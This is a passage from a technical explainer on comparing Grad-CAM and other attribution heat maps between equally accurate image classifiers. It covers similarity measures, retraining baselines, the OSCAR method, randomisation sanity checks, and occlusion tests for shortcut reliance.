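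Two models are a sensible start for DivDis and D-BAT. When Benoit and colleagues increased the number from two to five on Waterbirds, using the second-best networks, D-BAT's score stayed at 57.1% and DivDis's stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%. DivDis got worse with 64 heads. But on the four-block composites, going from two heads to four raised accuracy on the house number from 66.5% to 75.1%, so the number of heads should reflect the number of plausible cues. The gradient-alignment penalty needs many more models, and the best results above came from 96.

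### Setting the accuracy tolerance

A tight tolerance can exclude the models that diversity training is meant to find. In the four-block composites, any tolerance below 31 percentage points excludes a model that uses only the vehicle, because its highest possible accuracy is 31 points below that of a model that uses only the digit. Natural pictures can have a milder version of this problem. Teney and colleagues give the example of birds photographed against blue sky. The sky may identify the birds more reliably than their shape does, so a model that uses shape may be slightly less accurate on ordinary test pictures, and a tolerance of zero would then exclude it.

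A tolerance can also be too small for the test set to measure reliably. With 1,000 test pictures and an accuracy of about 95%, the standard error is roughly 0.7 percentage points, so a tolerance of 0.2 points would admit or exclude models largely by luck. The spread in accuracy among ordinary retrained copies sets another lower limit. The upper limit depends on how much accuracy the user would give up for a model with a better basis for its decisions. Fixing the tolerance before looking at any heat maps prevents the investigator from adjusting it to admit a model with an appealing map.

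All the models should be judged by the same measure of error and against the same reference model. Li and colleagues describe a case in which a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, qualifies under one common measure of error but not under another. Which models qualify also depends on whether the tolerance is relative or absolute. If the reference model has a loss of 0.20, a relative tolerance of 5% admits models with losses up to 0.21, while an absolute tolerance of 0.05 admits models with losses up to 0.25. A loss based on probabilities also depends on a model's confidence, which diversity training may change without changing the predicted labels. For classifiers whose users see only the label, a tolerance in percentage points of accuracy is easier to interpret.

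## Comparing heat maps between models

The clearest demonstration that Grad-CAM can distinguish between two equally accurate classifiers comes from Lee and colleagues' work on DivDis. They trained two heads on images that each combined a digit with a photograph, then computed a map from each head for one randomly chosen training image. Both heads gave the image the same label, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the photograph. The heads received the same feature maps, so the difference comes from how each head uses them.

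This is a single image from a dataset built to keep the two cues in separate halves, and Lee and colleagues knew the two possible answers beforehand. On a chest X-ray or a street scene, the cues may overlap, and nobody has a complete list of them. Retraining the same model also changes its maps somewhat. A comparison on real pictures therefore needs rules fixed in advance, a numerical measure and a baseline.

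### Setting up the comparison

The pictures should be a random sample of held-out data, drawn before anyone looks at a map. The sample also has to be large enough, because agreement between maps can vary a lot from picture to picture. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) compared networks with quantised copies, whose weights are rounded to a lower precision. For EfficientNet-B0 with 8-bit weights, the correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps averaged 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.29 across pictures. The standard error of that average would be 0.13 for 5 random pictures and 0.03 for 100.

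Both models should receive the same pictures, cropped the same way, and the main comparison should use pictures to which both give the same label. Apicella and colleagues apply this rule to each pair of models separately. Requiring the whole pool to agree would discard far more data, because for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, at least two of their near-optimal networks disagreed. Reports should state how many pictures were discarded, since two models that agree only on easy pictures may seem more alike than they are. Pictures on which the models disagree need a separate analysis, with maps for both labels from both models.

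For the remaining pictures, both maps should explain the class that the models agree on and come from comparable layers, normally the last convolutional layer. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* describes heat maps from several depths of one DenseNet-121 that estimated the dimensions of the heart's left ventricle. Maps from the deepest block covered a broad area around the heart, while those from slightly earlier layers were more concentrated within the heart's outline.

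Networks with different designs may produce heat maps with different grid sizes. For a 224 by 224 image, VGG-16 produces a 14 by 14 map and ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 map. Adding up each 2 by 2 block of cells in the VGG-16 map puts both maps on the same grid. Enlarging the maps to the size of the image works for display, but it turns ResNet-50's 49 values into 50,176 without adding information. A significance test that treated those pixels as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

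The maps also need a common scale. The similarity measures in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) first divide each map by its sum. The maps should share a colour scale too. Otherwise, the strongest cell in each map appears in the same red whether it has 12% of the credit or 3%, although a 7 by 7 map with a maximum of 3% spreads its credit almost evenly.

*A deep learning-based computational pipeline predicts developmental outcome in retinal organoids* presents maps from three architectures on one colour scale, after standardising each map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising makes patterns easier to compare, but it also makes the contrasts in a nearly even map look as strong as those in any other map, which hides how concentrated the evidence is.

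### Four measures of similarity

**Share of heat in a region.** This is the credit inside a region R divided by the total:

share = (sum of L over the cells in R) / (sum of L over all cells)

The share is easy to interpret, but someone has to define the region first. Lee and colleagues suggest using the object boxes or outlines that some datasets provide. The region's size also matters, because an even map puts 40% of its heat in a region that covers 40% of the picture. The share also doesn't show where the heat falls within the region.

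**Top-k overlap** is the fraction of the k strongest cells that two maps have in common. It ignores how much credit each of these cells has, so a cell with 50% counts the same as one with 5%. If a Grad-CAM map has fewer than k cells above zero, the software fills the remaining places with cells tied at zero, often in the order it stores them, which can create overlap between unrelated maps.

**Rank correlation.** Spearman's version ranks the n cells of each map and compares the ranks:

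ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a cell's two ranks. When cells tie, the usual method is to give them their average rank and calculate an ordinary correlation between the ranks. All cells count equally, so agreement about the background can hide disagreement about the most important cells. Suppose two 49-cell maps rank their cells identically, except that the top four cells in each map are ranked 5 to 8, in the same order, in the other. Eight cells then differ by 4 places, so Σd² is 128 and ρ is 0.99, although the maps share none of their top four cells.

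**Structural similarity (SSIM).** This measure, originally designed for comparing pictures, combines the means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy of two maps x and y:

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Software usually calculates SSIM in small windows and averages the results. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated noise gets very low SSIM scores. A low score may therefore mean that two models use different regions, or only that the attribution method is noisy.

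The earlier example of models P, Q and R shows how the measures can disagree. P and Q both put all their credit on the digit. P puts 70% on the left cell and 30% on the right, and Q does the reverse. R puts 30% and 70% on the two cells of the photograph. The SSIM values below treat the four cells as one window and leave out the constants.

| Measure | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat on the digit | 100% and 100% | 100% and 0% |
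| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.78 | −0.89 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | −0.76 |

Only top-1 overlap fails to distinguish the two pairs, and increasing k to 2 fixes this. The best k for a real image is rarely this obvious, so reporting several values is worthwhile.

Rabbi and colleagues calculated three measures on the same Grad-CAM maps. They compared each full-precision network with its 8-bit copy on photographs of pizza and steak and of motorbikes and bicycles. The last column gives the intersection over union (IoU) of the top 20% of pixels.

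| Network | Correlation | SSIM | Top-20% IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The networks rank in the same order on all three measures, but the values differ widely. A score of 0.64 is low for a correlation between these maps but fairly high for an IoU, since two random selections of 20% of a map would have an IoU of only 0.11. A threshold chosen for one measure therefore can't be used for another. The results also show that rounding a network's weights alone can change its maps considerably.

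Maps that keep their negative values can be compared either with their signs or by absolute value. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses rank correlation both ways. With absolute values, a cell that contributes +3 in one model and −3 in the other counts as perfect agreement, although it supports the class in one and opposes it in the other.

### Overlap by chance

When two models are compared on the top 10 of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 map, picking cells at random would give them 10 × 10/49 = 2.04 shared cells on average, an overlap of about 0.20. They would share at least three cells in about a third of pictures, so an overlap of 0.30 on a single picture is weak evidence that the models have anything in common.

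Random cells are also too low a standard, because real maps are smooth and the main object is often near the middle of a photograph. Two models' maps could overlap well above 0.20 just because both are concentrated near the centre. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) discusses the same problem in programs that predict where people will look in a picture. One of its metrics, shuffled AUC, uses the places people looked at in other pictures as negative examples. Those places tend to be central too, so always predicting the centre doesn't improve a program's score.

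A similar control works for heat maps. The investigator pairs one model's map of a picture with the other model's map of a different picture from the same class, and calculates the overlap as before. If the two models' maps of the same picture overlap more than this, the excess depends on the particular picture. Arun and colleagues used such a baseline, the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps, to check whether maps changed when they replaced a network's weights with random ones. Grad-CAM passed, because its maps from before and after the change were less similar than the baseline.

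Other results show why such checks are necessary. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that coarse maps, including Grad-CAM's, stay more alike after randomisation than finer maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives a more extreme example with LIME and KernelSHAP, which assign credit to patches whose outlines follow the edges in a picture. After all the convolutional and linear layers were randomised, a measure based on the direction of edges in the maps still gave a correlation of about 0.86 on two networks, although the rank correlation was low. The patch outlines come from the picture, so they stay the same whatever the network has learned.

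### The retraining baseline

Models trained by the same recipe can produce different heat maps, so a low overlap between two models does not show that their training recipes lead to different evidence. The retraining baseline measures this variation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the top 10 cells overlap by 0.30 between two recipes and by 0.70 between retrained copies of the same recipe. The recipes then differ by much more than retraining alone would explain. If the copies overlapped by only 0.35, retraining could explain almost all of the apparent difference between the recipes.

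One way to estimate the baseline is to train five models with each recipe, which gives 10 pairs within each recipe and 25 pairs between them. The pairs are not independent, since each model belongs to several, so a significance test should shuffle the recipe labels across models, not across pairs. There are 126 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five. If the gap between within-group and between-group overlap is largest for the true division, the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. With three models per recipe there are only 10 divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1.

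The baseline depends on the architecture and the threshold. For example, Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten heads on each network to predict authenticity. The table gives the average IoU between the heads' Grad-CAM maps. For comparison, the last row gives the approximate value for random selections of the same size.

| Network | Top 5% | Top 15% | Top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
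| Barlow Twins | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Random selection | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

An IoU of 0.5 at the top 5% would be unusually low for two VGG-16 heads but above average for two DenseNet heads, so recipes with different architectures need separate baselines. The baseline also depends on the attribution method. With LIME, the top-5% IoU for Barlow Twins was 0.52 instead of 0.77. For Barlow Twins and EfficientNet-B3, the maps also tended to be more consistent on pictures that people had rated as more authentic, so an investigator should measure the baseline on the same pictures as the main comparison.

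Heat maps from networks of the same architecture sometimes agree too little for a comparison with another model to be useful. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports correlations between saliency maps from networks of the same architecture trained on different portions of a set of eye images to detect glaucoma. For VGG-19 and InceptionV3, the median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25 across seven attribution methods. With agreement this low, a weak correlation with another model is almost no help in judging whether that model relies on different evidence.

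The type of image can also change how much two models' heat maps agree. *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* compares a convolutional network with a vision transformer on brain scans. On slices that divide the front of the brain from the back, the top 10% of the two models' average maps had a Dice overlap of 0.64 using one attribution method and 0.67 using another. On slices that divide left from right, the maps had little or no overlap, so averaging the results over both types of slice would have hidden the difference.

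### From single pictures to a dataset

Average overlap measures how much two models differ, but not whether a suspected shortcut explains the difference. Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations) for this purpose and presented it in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. It compares three models across a whole test set:

- The test model is the one under investigation. Its training data may link the label to another attribute, as when most of the blond people in a set of photographs are women.
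- The balanced model learns the same task from data with roughly equal numbers of each combination of label and attribute.
- The attribute model learns to predict the attribute, in this case gender.

If the test model uses gender to predict hair colour, its most important regions should resemble those of the gender classifier in ways that the balanced model's do not. The procedure has four steps:

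1. Compute a map from each model for every test picture. Achara and colleagues normally used Grad-CAM at the last convolutional block and divided each map by its sum.
2. Divide every picture into the same regions, average the credit within each region, and rank the regions by importance.
3. Take the median rank of each region across all the pictures. These medians form the model's rank profile.
4. Calculate the correlations between the three profiles.

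Ranking the regions within each picture keeps a few pictures with extreme values from dominating the profile. Achara and colleagues also tried averaging the credit across pictures before ranking the regions, and found this less informative.

The pairwise correlation, r_TA, compares the test model's profile with the attribute model's. It can be high for an innocent reason, for example because both models use the face and ignore the corners of the picture. The other two correlations use the balanced model to remove this shared pattern. If r_TB is the correlation between the test and balanced profiles and r_AB is the one between the attribute and balanced profiles, then

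partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)]

deviation-based correlation = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √(1 − r_TB²)

The partial correlation adjusts both the test model's and the attribute model's profiles by removing the part that the balanced model's profile can predict. The deviation-based correlation adjusts only the test model's profile, so it measures whether the test model differs from the balanced model in the direction of the attribute model.

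Suppose r_TA is 0.80, r_TB is 0.50 and r_AB is 0.60. The partial correlation is 0.50/0.69 = 0.72, and the deviation-based correlation is 0.50/0.87 = 0.58. If r_TA were only 0.30, both correlations would be zero, because the balanced profile would account for all of the similarity.

### Results on faces, X-rays and brain scans

Achara and colleagues built a strong shortcut into each test model's training data. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, they used 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men who were not blond, and only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. Gender therefore predicted hair colour in 99.5% of the pictures. They used the same numbers for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to link sex with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the training data from ADNI, a collection of brain scans, sex predicted Alzheimer's disease in all but 29 of 1,347 scans.

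The table gives the partial correlations. The ranges cover different ways of dividing the pictures into regions. For the brain scans, the regions came from an anatomical atlas and the network was a three-dimensional ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Label and linked attribute | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair, gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion, sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
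| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease, sex | 0.89 | – |

To check that the method didn't give every model high values like these, Achara and colleagues weakened the shortcut in steps, until the exceptions made up 40% of the training pictures for faces and X-rays. The partial correlation went from strongly positive to negative on CelebA and fell towards zero on CheXpert. The pairwise correlation changed less, and hardly at all on CheXpert. Achara and colleagues suggest that the patterns differ because gender cues are concentrated in parts of the face, while sex cues are spread across a chest X-ray, but they acknowledge that they can't be certain.

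The models' internal features were a much poorer guide. Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the features of each CelebA ResNet-50. Its AUC was 0.982 for the test model and 0.972 for the balanced model, so both networks contained almost the same information about gender, even though the balanced model had much higher accuracy in its worst group.

OSCAR can also show which regions produce the partial correlation. On CelebA, the lower part of the face contributed strongly when the shortcut was strong. Achara and colleagues used these contributions to reweight positions when the network averaged its last feature maps. On CelebA, this raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffling the contributions between positions gave an average of 21.1%. On CheXpert, reweighting raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3%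 and lowered InceptionV3's from 34.6% to 33.4%. These results give good support for the regional map on faces but little on X-rays.

### Stability and limits

Achara and colleagues trained 100 copies of each model with different seeds and found evidence that OSCAR's correlations stay stable after retraining. On CelebA, the deviation-based correlation was slightly less stable than the other two. Stability also depended on the combination of network and attribution method. VGG-16 gave more stable results with layer-wise relevance propagation than with Grad-CAM, while the reverse was true of MobileNetV3-Large.

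Their significance test is less convincing than this evidence from retraining. They shuffle the regions of the profiles 10,000 times and check how often the shuffled correlation is as strong as the real one. Shuffling treats the regions as interchangeable, but neighbouring regions in a Grad-CAM map tend to have similar values. ResNet-50's map has only 49 cells for these pictures, which is fewer than the regions in any division used for faces and X-rays. The p-values are therefore likely to be too small.

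OSCAR requires the pictures to be roughly aligned, so that a region contains the same kind of content in each one. Cropped faces, chest X-rays and brain scans matched to an atlas are aligned in this way, but photographs in which a cow may stand anywhere are not. For those, an investigator could outline the animal in each picture and compare what share of each model's heat falls on the animal rather than the background. The median rank can also hide a shortcut that affects only some of the pictures, such as a chest drain visible in one X-ray out of ten.

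An investigator could use OSCAR to compare two equally accurate classifiers, although Achara and colleagues did not design it for this and their test and balanced models had very different worst-group accuracies. The investigator would use each classifier in turn as the test model and keep the balanced and attribute models the same. The classifier with the higher partial correlation would be more likely to be using the attribute. Achara and colleagues make each heat map for the label that the model itself predicts, so the comparison should include only pictures to which both classifiers give the same label. The investigator would also need to retrain each classifier several times, to check that the gap between the two partial correlations is larger than the variation between retrained copies.

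## Testing whether the highlighted region drives the prediction

Two classifiers may rely on the same region even if their heat maps differ by more than the retraining baseline. For example, adding the same amount to both class scores changes a Grad-CAM map without changing any of the model's probabilities. Two classifiers with identical maps may also use the picture differently. One may recognise a bird from either its head or its tail, while the other needs both. A developer can also alter a model's heat maps without changing its accuracy.

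A difference between heat maps suggests a hypothesis about what each model uses. Randomising the network's weights can expose an unreliable map, and so can repeating the comparison with another attribution method. Changing the image and measuring each model's accuracy is a more direct check because it tests the predictions.

### Randomising the weights

A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when someone destroys what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* made this into a test with three steps:

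1. Compute the map of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, and compute the map again.
3. Continue down to the first layer, measuring at each stage how similar the new map is to the original.

In these experiments from 2018, plain input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. Maps from both methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

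The result of a weight-randomization test can depend on how the investigator measures similarity between maps. After several blocks of an Inception network were randomized, its integrated gradients map still showed a bird's outline, although the rank correlation between the signed maps from before and after had dropped to zero. Measured by structural similarity (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed the test.

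A second test trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This copy does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) repeated the first test on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network that identified crop diseases from photographs of leaves with 99.4% accuracy. They compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of a picture. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original map for 40 pictures of apple leaves.

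| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Final layer and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The above and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's maps hardly depended on the final layer, which turns features into a diagnosis. Grad-CAM's maps depended on it more, but their correlation of 0.39 is well above zero. When only the final layer is random, the feature maps are still the trained ones, and a random mixture of them will probably be stronger on the leaf than on the plain background. The maps from two heads on this network might therefore have a correlation of around 0.4 even if the heads had learned nothing in common.

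The test also depends on the pictures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit, which is the correct answer for the trained network. In that case, the similarity of the maps can't be used to judge the attribution method.

Yona and Greenfeld made pictures that contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The result was similar for pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. Whether guided backpropagation passes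 the test therefore depends on the task.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence for a method. Grad-CAM passes, yet it also highlighted parts of the picture that the restricted VGG-16 could not use. An investigator using the test should run it on pictures with several competing objects, where the correct map and a random network's map are likely to differ.

### Repeating the comparison with another method

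Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered disagreements.

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement for a ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, calculated over individual pixels, and 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, calculated over whole regions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because LIME and KernelSHAP work in similar ways and had only a few regions to rank. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on how finely a method divides the picture. They did not include Grad-CAM in the experiment.

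In a separate survey, 14 participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one that was easiest to implement. Five described no way of resolving the disagreement, and two measured how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

Krishna and colleagues also showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions from tabular data. About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one were that it fitted their intuition better. For image classifiers, choosing by intuition favours whichever map covers the object.

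A better approach is to choose the second method before seeing any maps, apply it to every model, and check whether the difference between the models persists. Suppose Grad-CAM assigns the digit 80% of the credit for model A and 20% for model B. If occlusion gives 65% and 30%, the exact shares differ, but both methods still indicate that A relies more on the digit. If occlusion gives 50% for both, the Grad-CAM result needs another explanation.

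Occlusion is a useful second method because it doesn't use gradients and so is less likely to share Grad-CAM's errors. If the second method does use gradients, the investigator should use the same layer as for Grad-CAM.

Either method may be correct even when it highlights something other than the labelled object. Rao and colleagues describe a grid of photographs containing two breeds of dog. The network had classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, the second dog also affected the score for the first dog's breed, so occlusion highlighted both dogs.

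### Changing one region at a time

Composite images allow a more direct test. To randomise the digit, the investigator replaces it with a zero or a one at random, leaves the photograph alone and takes the correct label from the photograph. To randomise the photograph, the investigator does the reverse. Suppose models A and B both score 99% on the original pictures. With invented numbers, the results might be:

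| | Digit randomised | Photograph randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 99% |
| Model B | 99% | 50% |

Model A's accuracy falls to chance when the digit is unreliable but does not drop when the photograph is unreliable, so Model A uses the digit. Model B uses the photograph. If A's heat map highlights the digit and B's highlights the photograph, this result confirms both maps.

A model that can use both halves is harder to identify. Suppose model C adds up the evidence from the two halves. Covering either the digit or the photograph with a blank patch leaves the other half visible, so C stays accurate. Randomising one half is a harsher test, because the random half supports the wrong class in 50% of the pictures. In those pictures the evidence from the two halves cancels out and C does no better than chance, so its overall accuracy is about 75%.

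No model can score 99% in both randomising tests. When an image joins a zero to a truck, the correct label comes from the truck in the first test and from the zero in the second, so a model's answer can be right in only one of them.

Model D answers "A" only when it detects both a zero and a car, and answers "B" otherwise. It also scores about 99% on the original pictures. If the investigator covers either half, D always answers "B" and scores 50%. The invented results for all four models are:

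| | Digit randomised | Photograph randomised | Digit covered | Photograph covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| Model B | 99% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Model C | 75% | 75% | 99% | 99% |
| Model D | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Randomising does not distinguish model C from model D, but covering does. A region is sufficient if the model keeps its prediction when it receives only that region, and necessary if the prediction changes when that region is removed. For model C, either half is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Model D needs both halves of a picture of a zero and a car, so neither half is sufficient. Both models could have a heat map that divides the credit equally between the halves.

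With only two regions, covering one is the same as keeping the other, so a single experiment tests both necessity and sufficiency. An ordinary photograph has many regions, so the investigator has to run two tests, first covering only the highlighted region and then covering everything else. If covering the highlighted region doesn't change the prediction, the map may be wrong, or the model may be able to use another part of the picture instead. Keeping only the highlighted region helps to distinguish these explanations. *SUNY* (2023) bases its heat maps for convolutional networks on both necessity and sufficiency.

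A suspected shortcut also allows a third kind of test, which adds the cue to pictures that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, call the result the spurious score:

spurious score = share of pictures that switch to class j when the cue is added

The calculation uses only pictures that lack the cue and the model does not already assign to class j, the class linked to the cue in training. For example, suppose a model assigns 200 hand X-rays to older age groups. If pasting a hospital's tag onto them moves 180 into the youngest group, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested. A high score shows that the cue can override the rest of the picture, but a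 cue with a low score may still have a weaker influence, such as changing predictions only in borderline cases.

### Pictures unlike anything in the training data

A photograph with a grey rectangle in the middle is unlike any image most classifiers were trained on. A model may mislabel it because the rectangle removed necessary evidence or because the picture is so unfamiliar. The rectangle can also act as evidence, for instance if the network responds to its edges or treats a smooth grey area as sky.

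In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) show how large this effect can be. They kept a random 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture and replaced the rest with a constant value. A ResNet-18 trained on whole pictures had 10.1% accuracy on these masked pictures, no better than guessing among the ten classes. Networks of the same design trained on masked pictures averaged 51.3%. The remaining pixels therefore contained a lot of information about the label, but the first network could not use it.

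There are several remedies, each with a drawback:

- **Swapping.** Filling the region with the same region from another picture keeps the content realistic. This works well on composites, but in an ordinary photograph it can leave a visible seam or introduce evidence for another class.
- **Several fills.** The investigator can repeat the test with a plain colour, a blur and a swap. A result that holds for all three is less likely to come from one unusual fill.
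- **Control regions.** Covering a region of equal size that neither map highlights shows how much accuracy each model loses from the covering alone.
- **Retraining on covered pictures.** This makes the pictures familiar, but it produces a new model. It shows what information remains in the pictures, and the original model may never have used that information.
- **Training with missing pixels.** Carter and colleagues removed a random 20% of pixels in both training and testing. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary pictures and rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on corrupted ones. The investigator has to do this for every model before the comparison begins, and it may change which evidence the models use.

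Models also differ in how much accuracy they lose when any part of an image is covered, so a single loss can mislead. Testing both models with the same two regions, equal in size, helps correct for this. In an invented example, covering a region highlighted only in model A's map lowers A's accuracy by 30 percentage points and model B's by 12. Covering a region highlighted only in B's map lowers A's accuracy by 5 points and B's by 28. A model that is sensitive to any covering would lose accuracy in both tests, so the gap between its two losses is more useful than either loss alone. Here, A loses 25 points more when the region from its own map is covered, and B loses 16 points more when the region from its own map is covered, which supports both maps.

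The same problem affects deletion and insertion scores, two common measures of a map's quality. Deletion removes pixels in order, from most to least important, and records the predicted class's probability at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a small area suggests that the map ranked the important pixels first. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

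Saini and Manikandan found that SmoothGrad did better than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.294, compared with 0.393) but worse on insertion (0.759, compared with 0.783). Grad-CAM's deletion scores were lower, at 0.319 to 0.366, for versions of the network trained on data divided among five simulated farms. They caution that these versions may have been more sensitive to altered pictures, so the lower scores do not show that the maps were better. Deleting pixels in random order would provide a baseline for each model, but they did not compute one.

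### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

Sufficiency tests can produce results that make no sense to a person. Carter and colleagues searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a confident prediction when all other pixels were set to the average value. They repeatedly removed the pixel whose removal lowered the model's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, the networks needed less than 5% of the image on average, or about 50 scattered pixels, to be at least 99% confident.

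ResNet-18 scored 94.8% on pictures reduced to their best 5% of pixels, almost the same as on whole pictures, and its average confidence was slightly higher. Four people labeling 100 of these pictures were right only 19.2% of the time. On ImageNet, an Inception network needed an average of 9% of the picture to be at least 90% confident. The pixels were often near the border or outside the object. For a pizza, they were concentrated on the plate and table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

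Carter and colleagues tested whether the networks' confidence was just a quirk of how they respond to strange pictures. They trained new networks using only the selected pixels, and these scored 95.0% on test pictures reduced in the same way. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that predict the label. But the first network also chose which pixels to keep in the test pictures, so the arrangement of those pixels may have revealed its prediction to the new networks and accounted for part of their accuracy.

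The selected pixels did not work for other models trained on whole pictures. Pixels chosen with one ResNet-18 gave an accuracy of 25.8% on a retrained copy, 29.2% on a ResNet-20 and 27.5% on VGG-16. Each set of pixels was found by searching for whatever kept one particular network confident, and the other networks may have failed because they respond differently to mostly blank pictures. The low accuracies are therefore not strong evidence that even retrained copies use different parts of a picture. Covering whole objects or regions is a better test of spatial evidence than searching for scattered pixels.

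These results also show that a plausible heat map alone can't establish whether the highlighted region is necessary for the prediction. A map may cover the pizza even when the network can identify the dish from the plate and table. The pizza may still contribute to the prediction on the whole picture.

### Whether people notice an unexpected shortcut

All of these tests require the investigator to choose which region to change. Evidence is mixed on whether heat maps help with this choice by revealing shortcuts that nobody suspected.

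Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a cue to one class in each dataset. The cue was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on the cue. They then used SSIM to measure how closely each model's maps of tagged pictures matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag.

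| Task | Gradients: model that uses the tag | Gradients: normal model | Integrated gradients: model that uses the tag | Integrated gradients: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag even for normal models, whose predictions rarely changed when the tag was added. For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient maps matched the ideal map better than the maps of the model that used the tag. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a model relied on it. Adding the tag and counting the changed predictions distinguished the models clearly. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so its false alarm rate could differ.

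They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, and influence functions, which find the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

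| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the shortcut model. SmoothGrad lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV rated it below the middle, but TCAV requires the user to have already thought of the concept to test.

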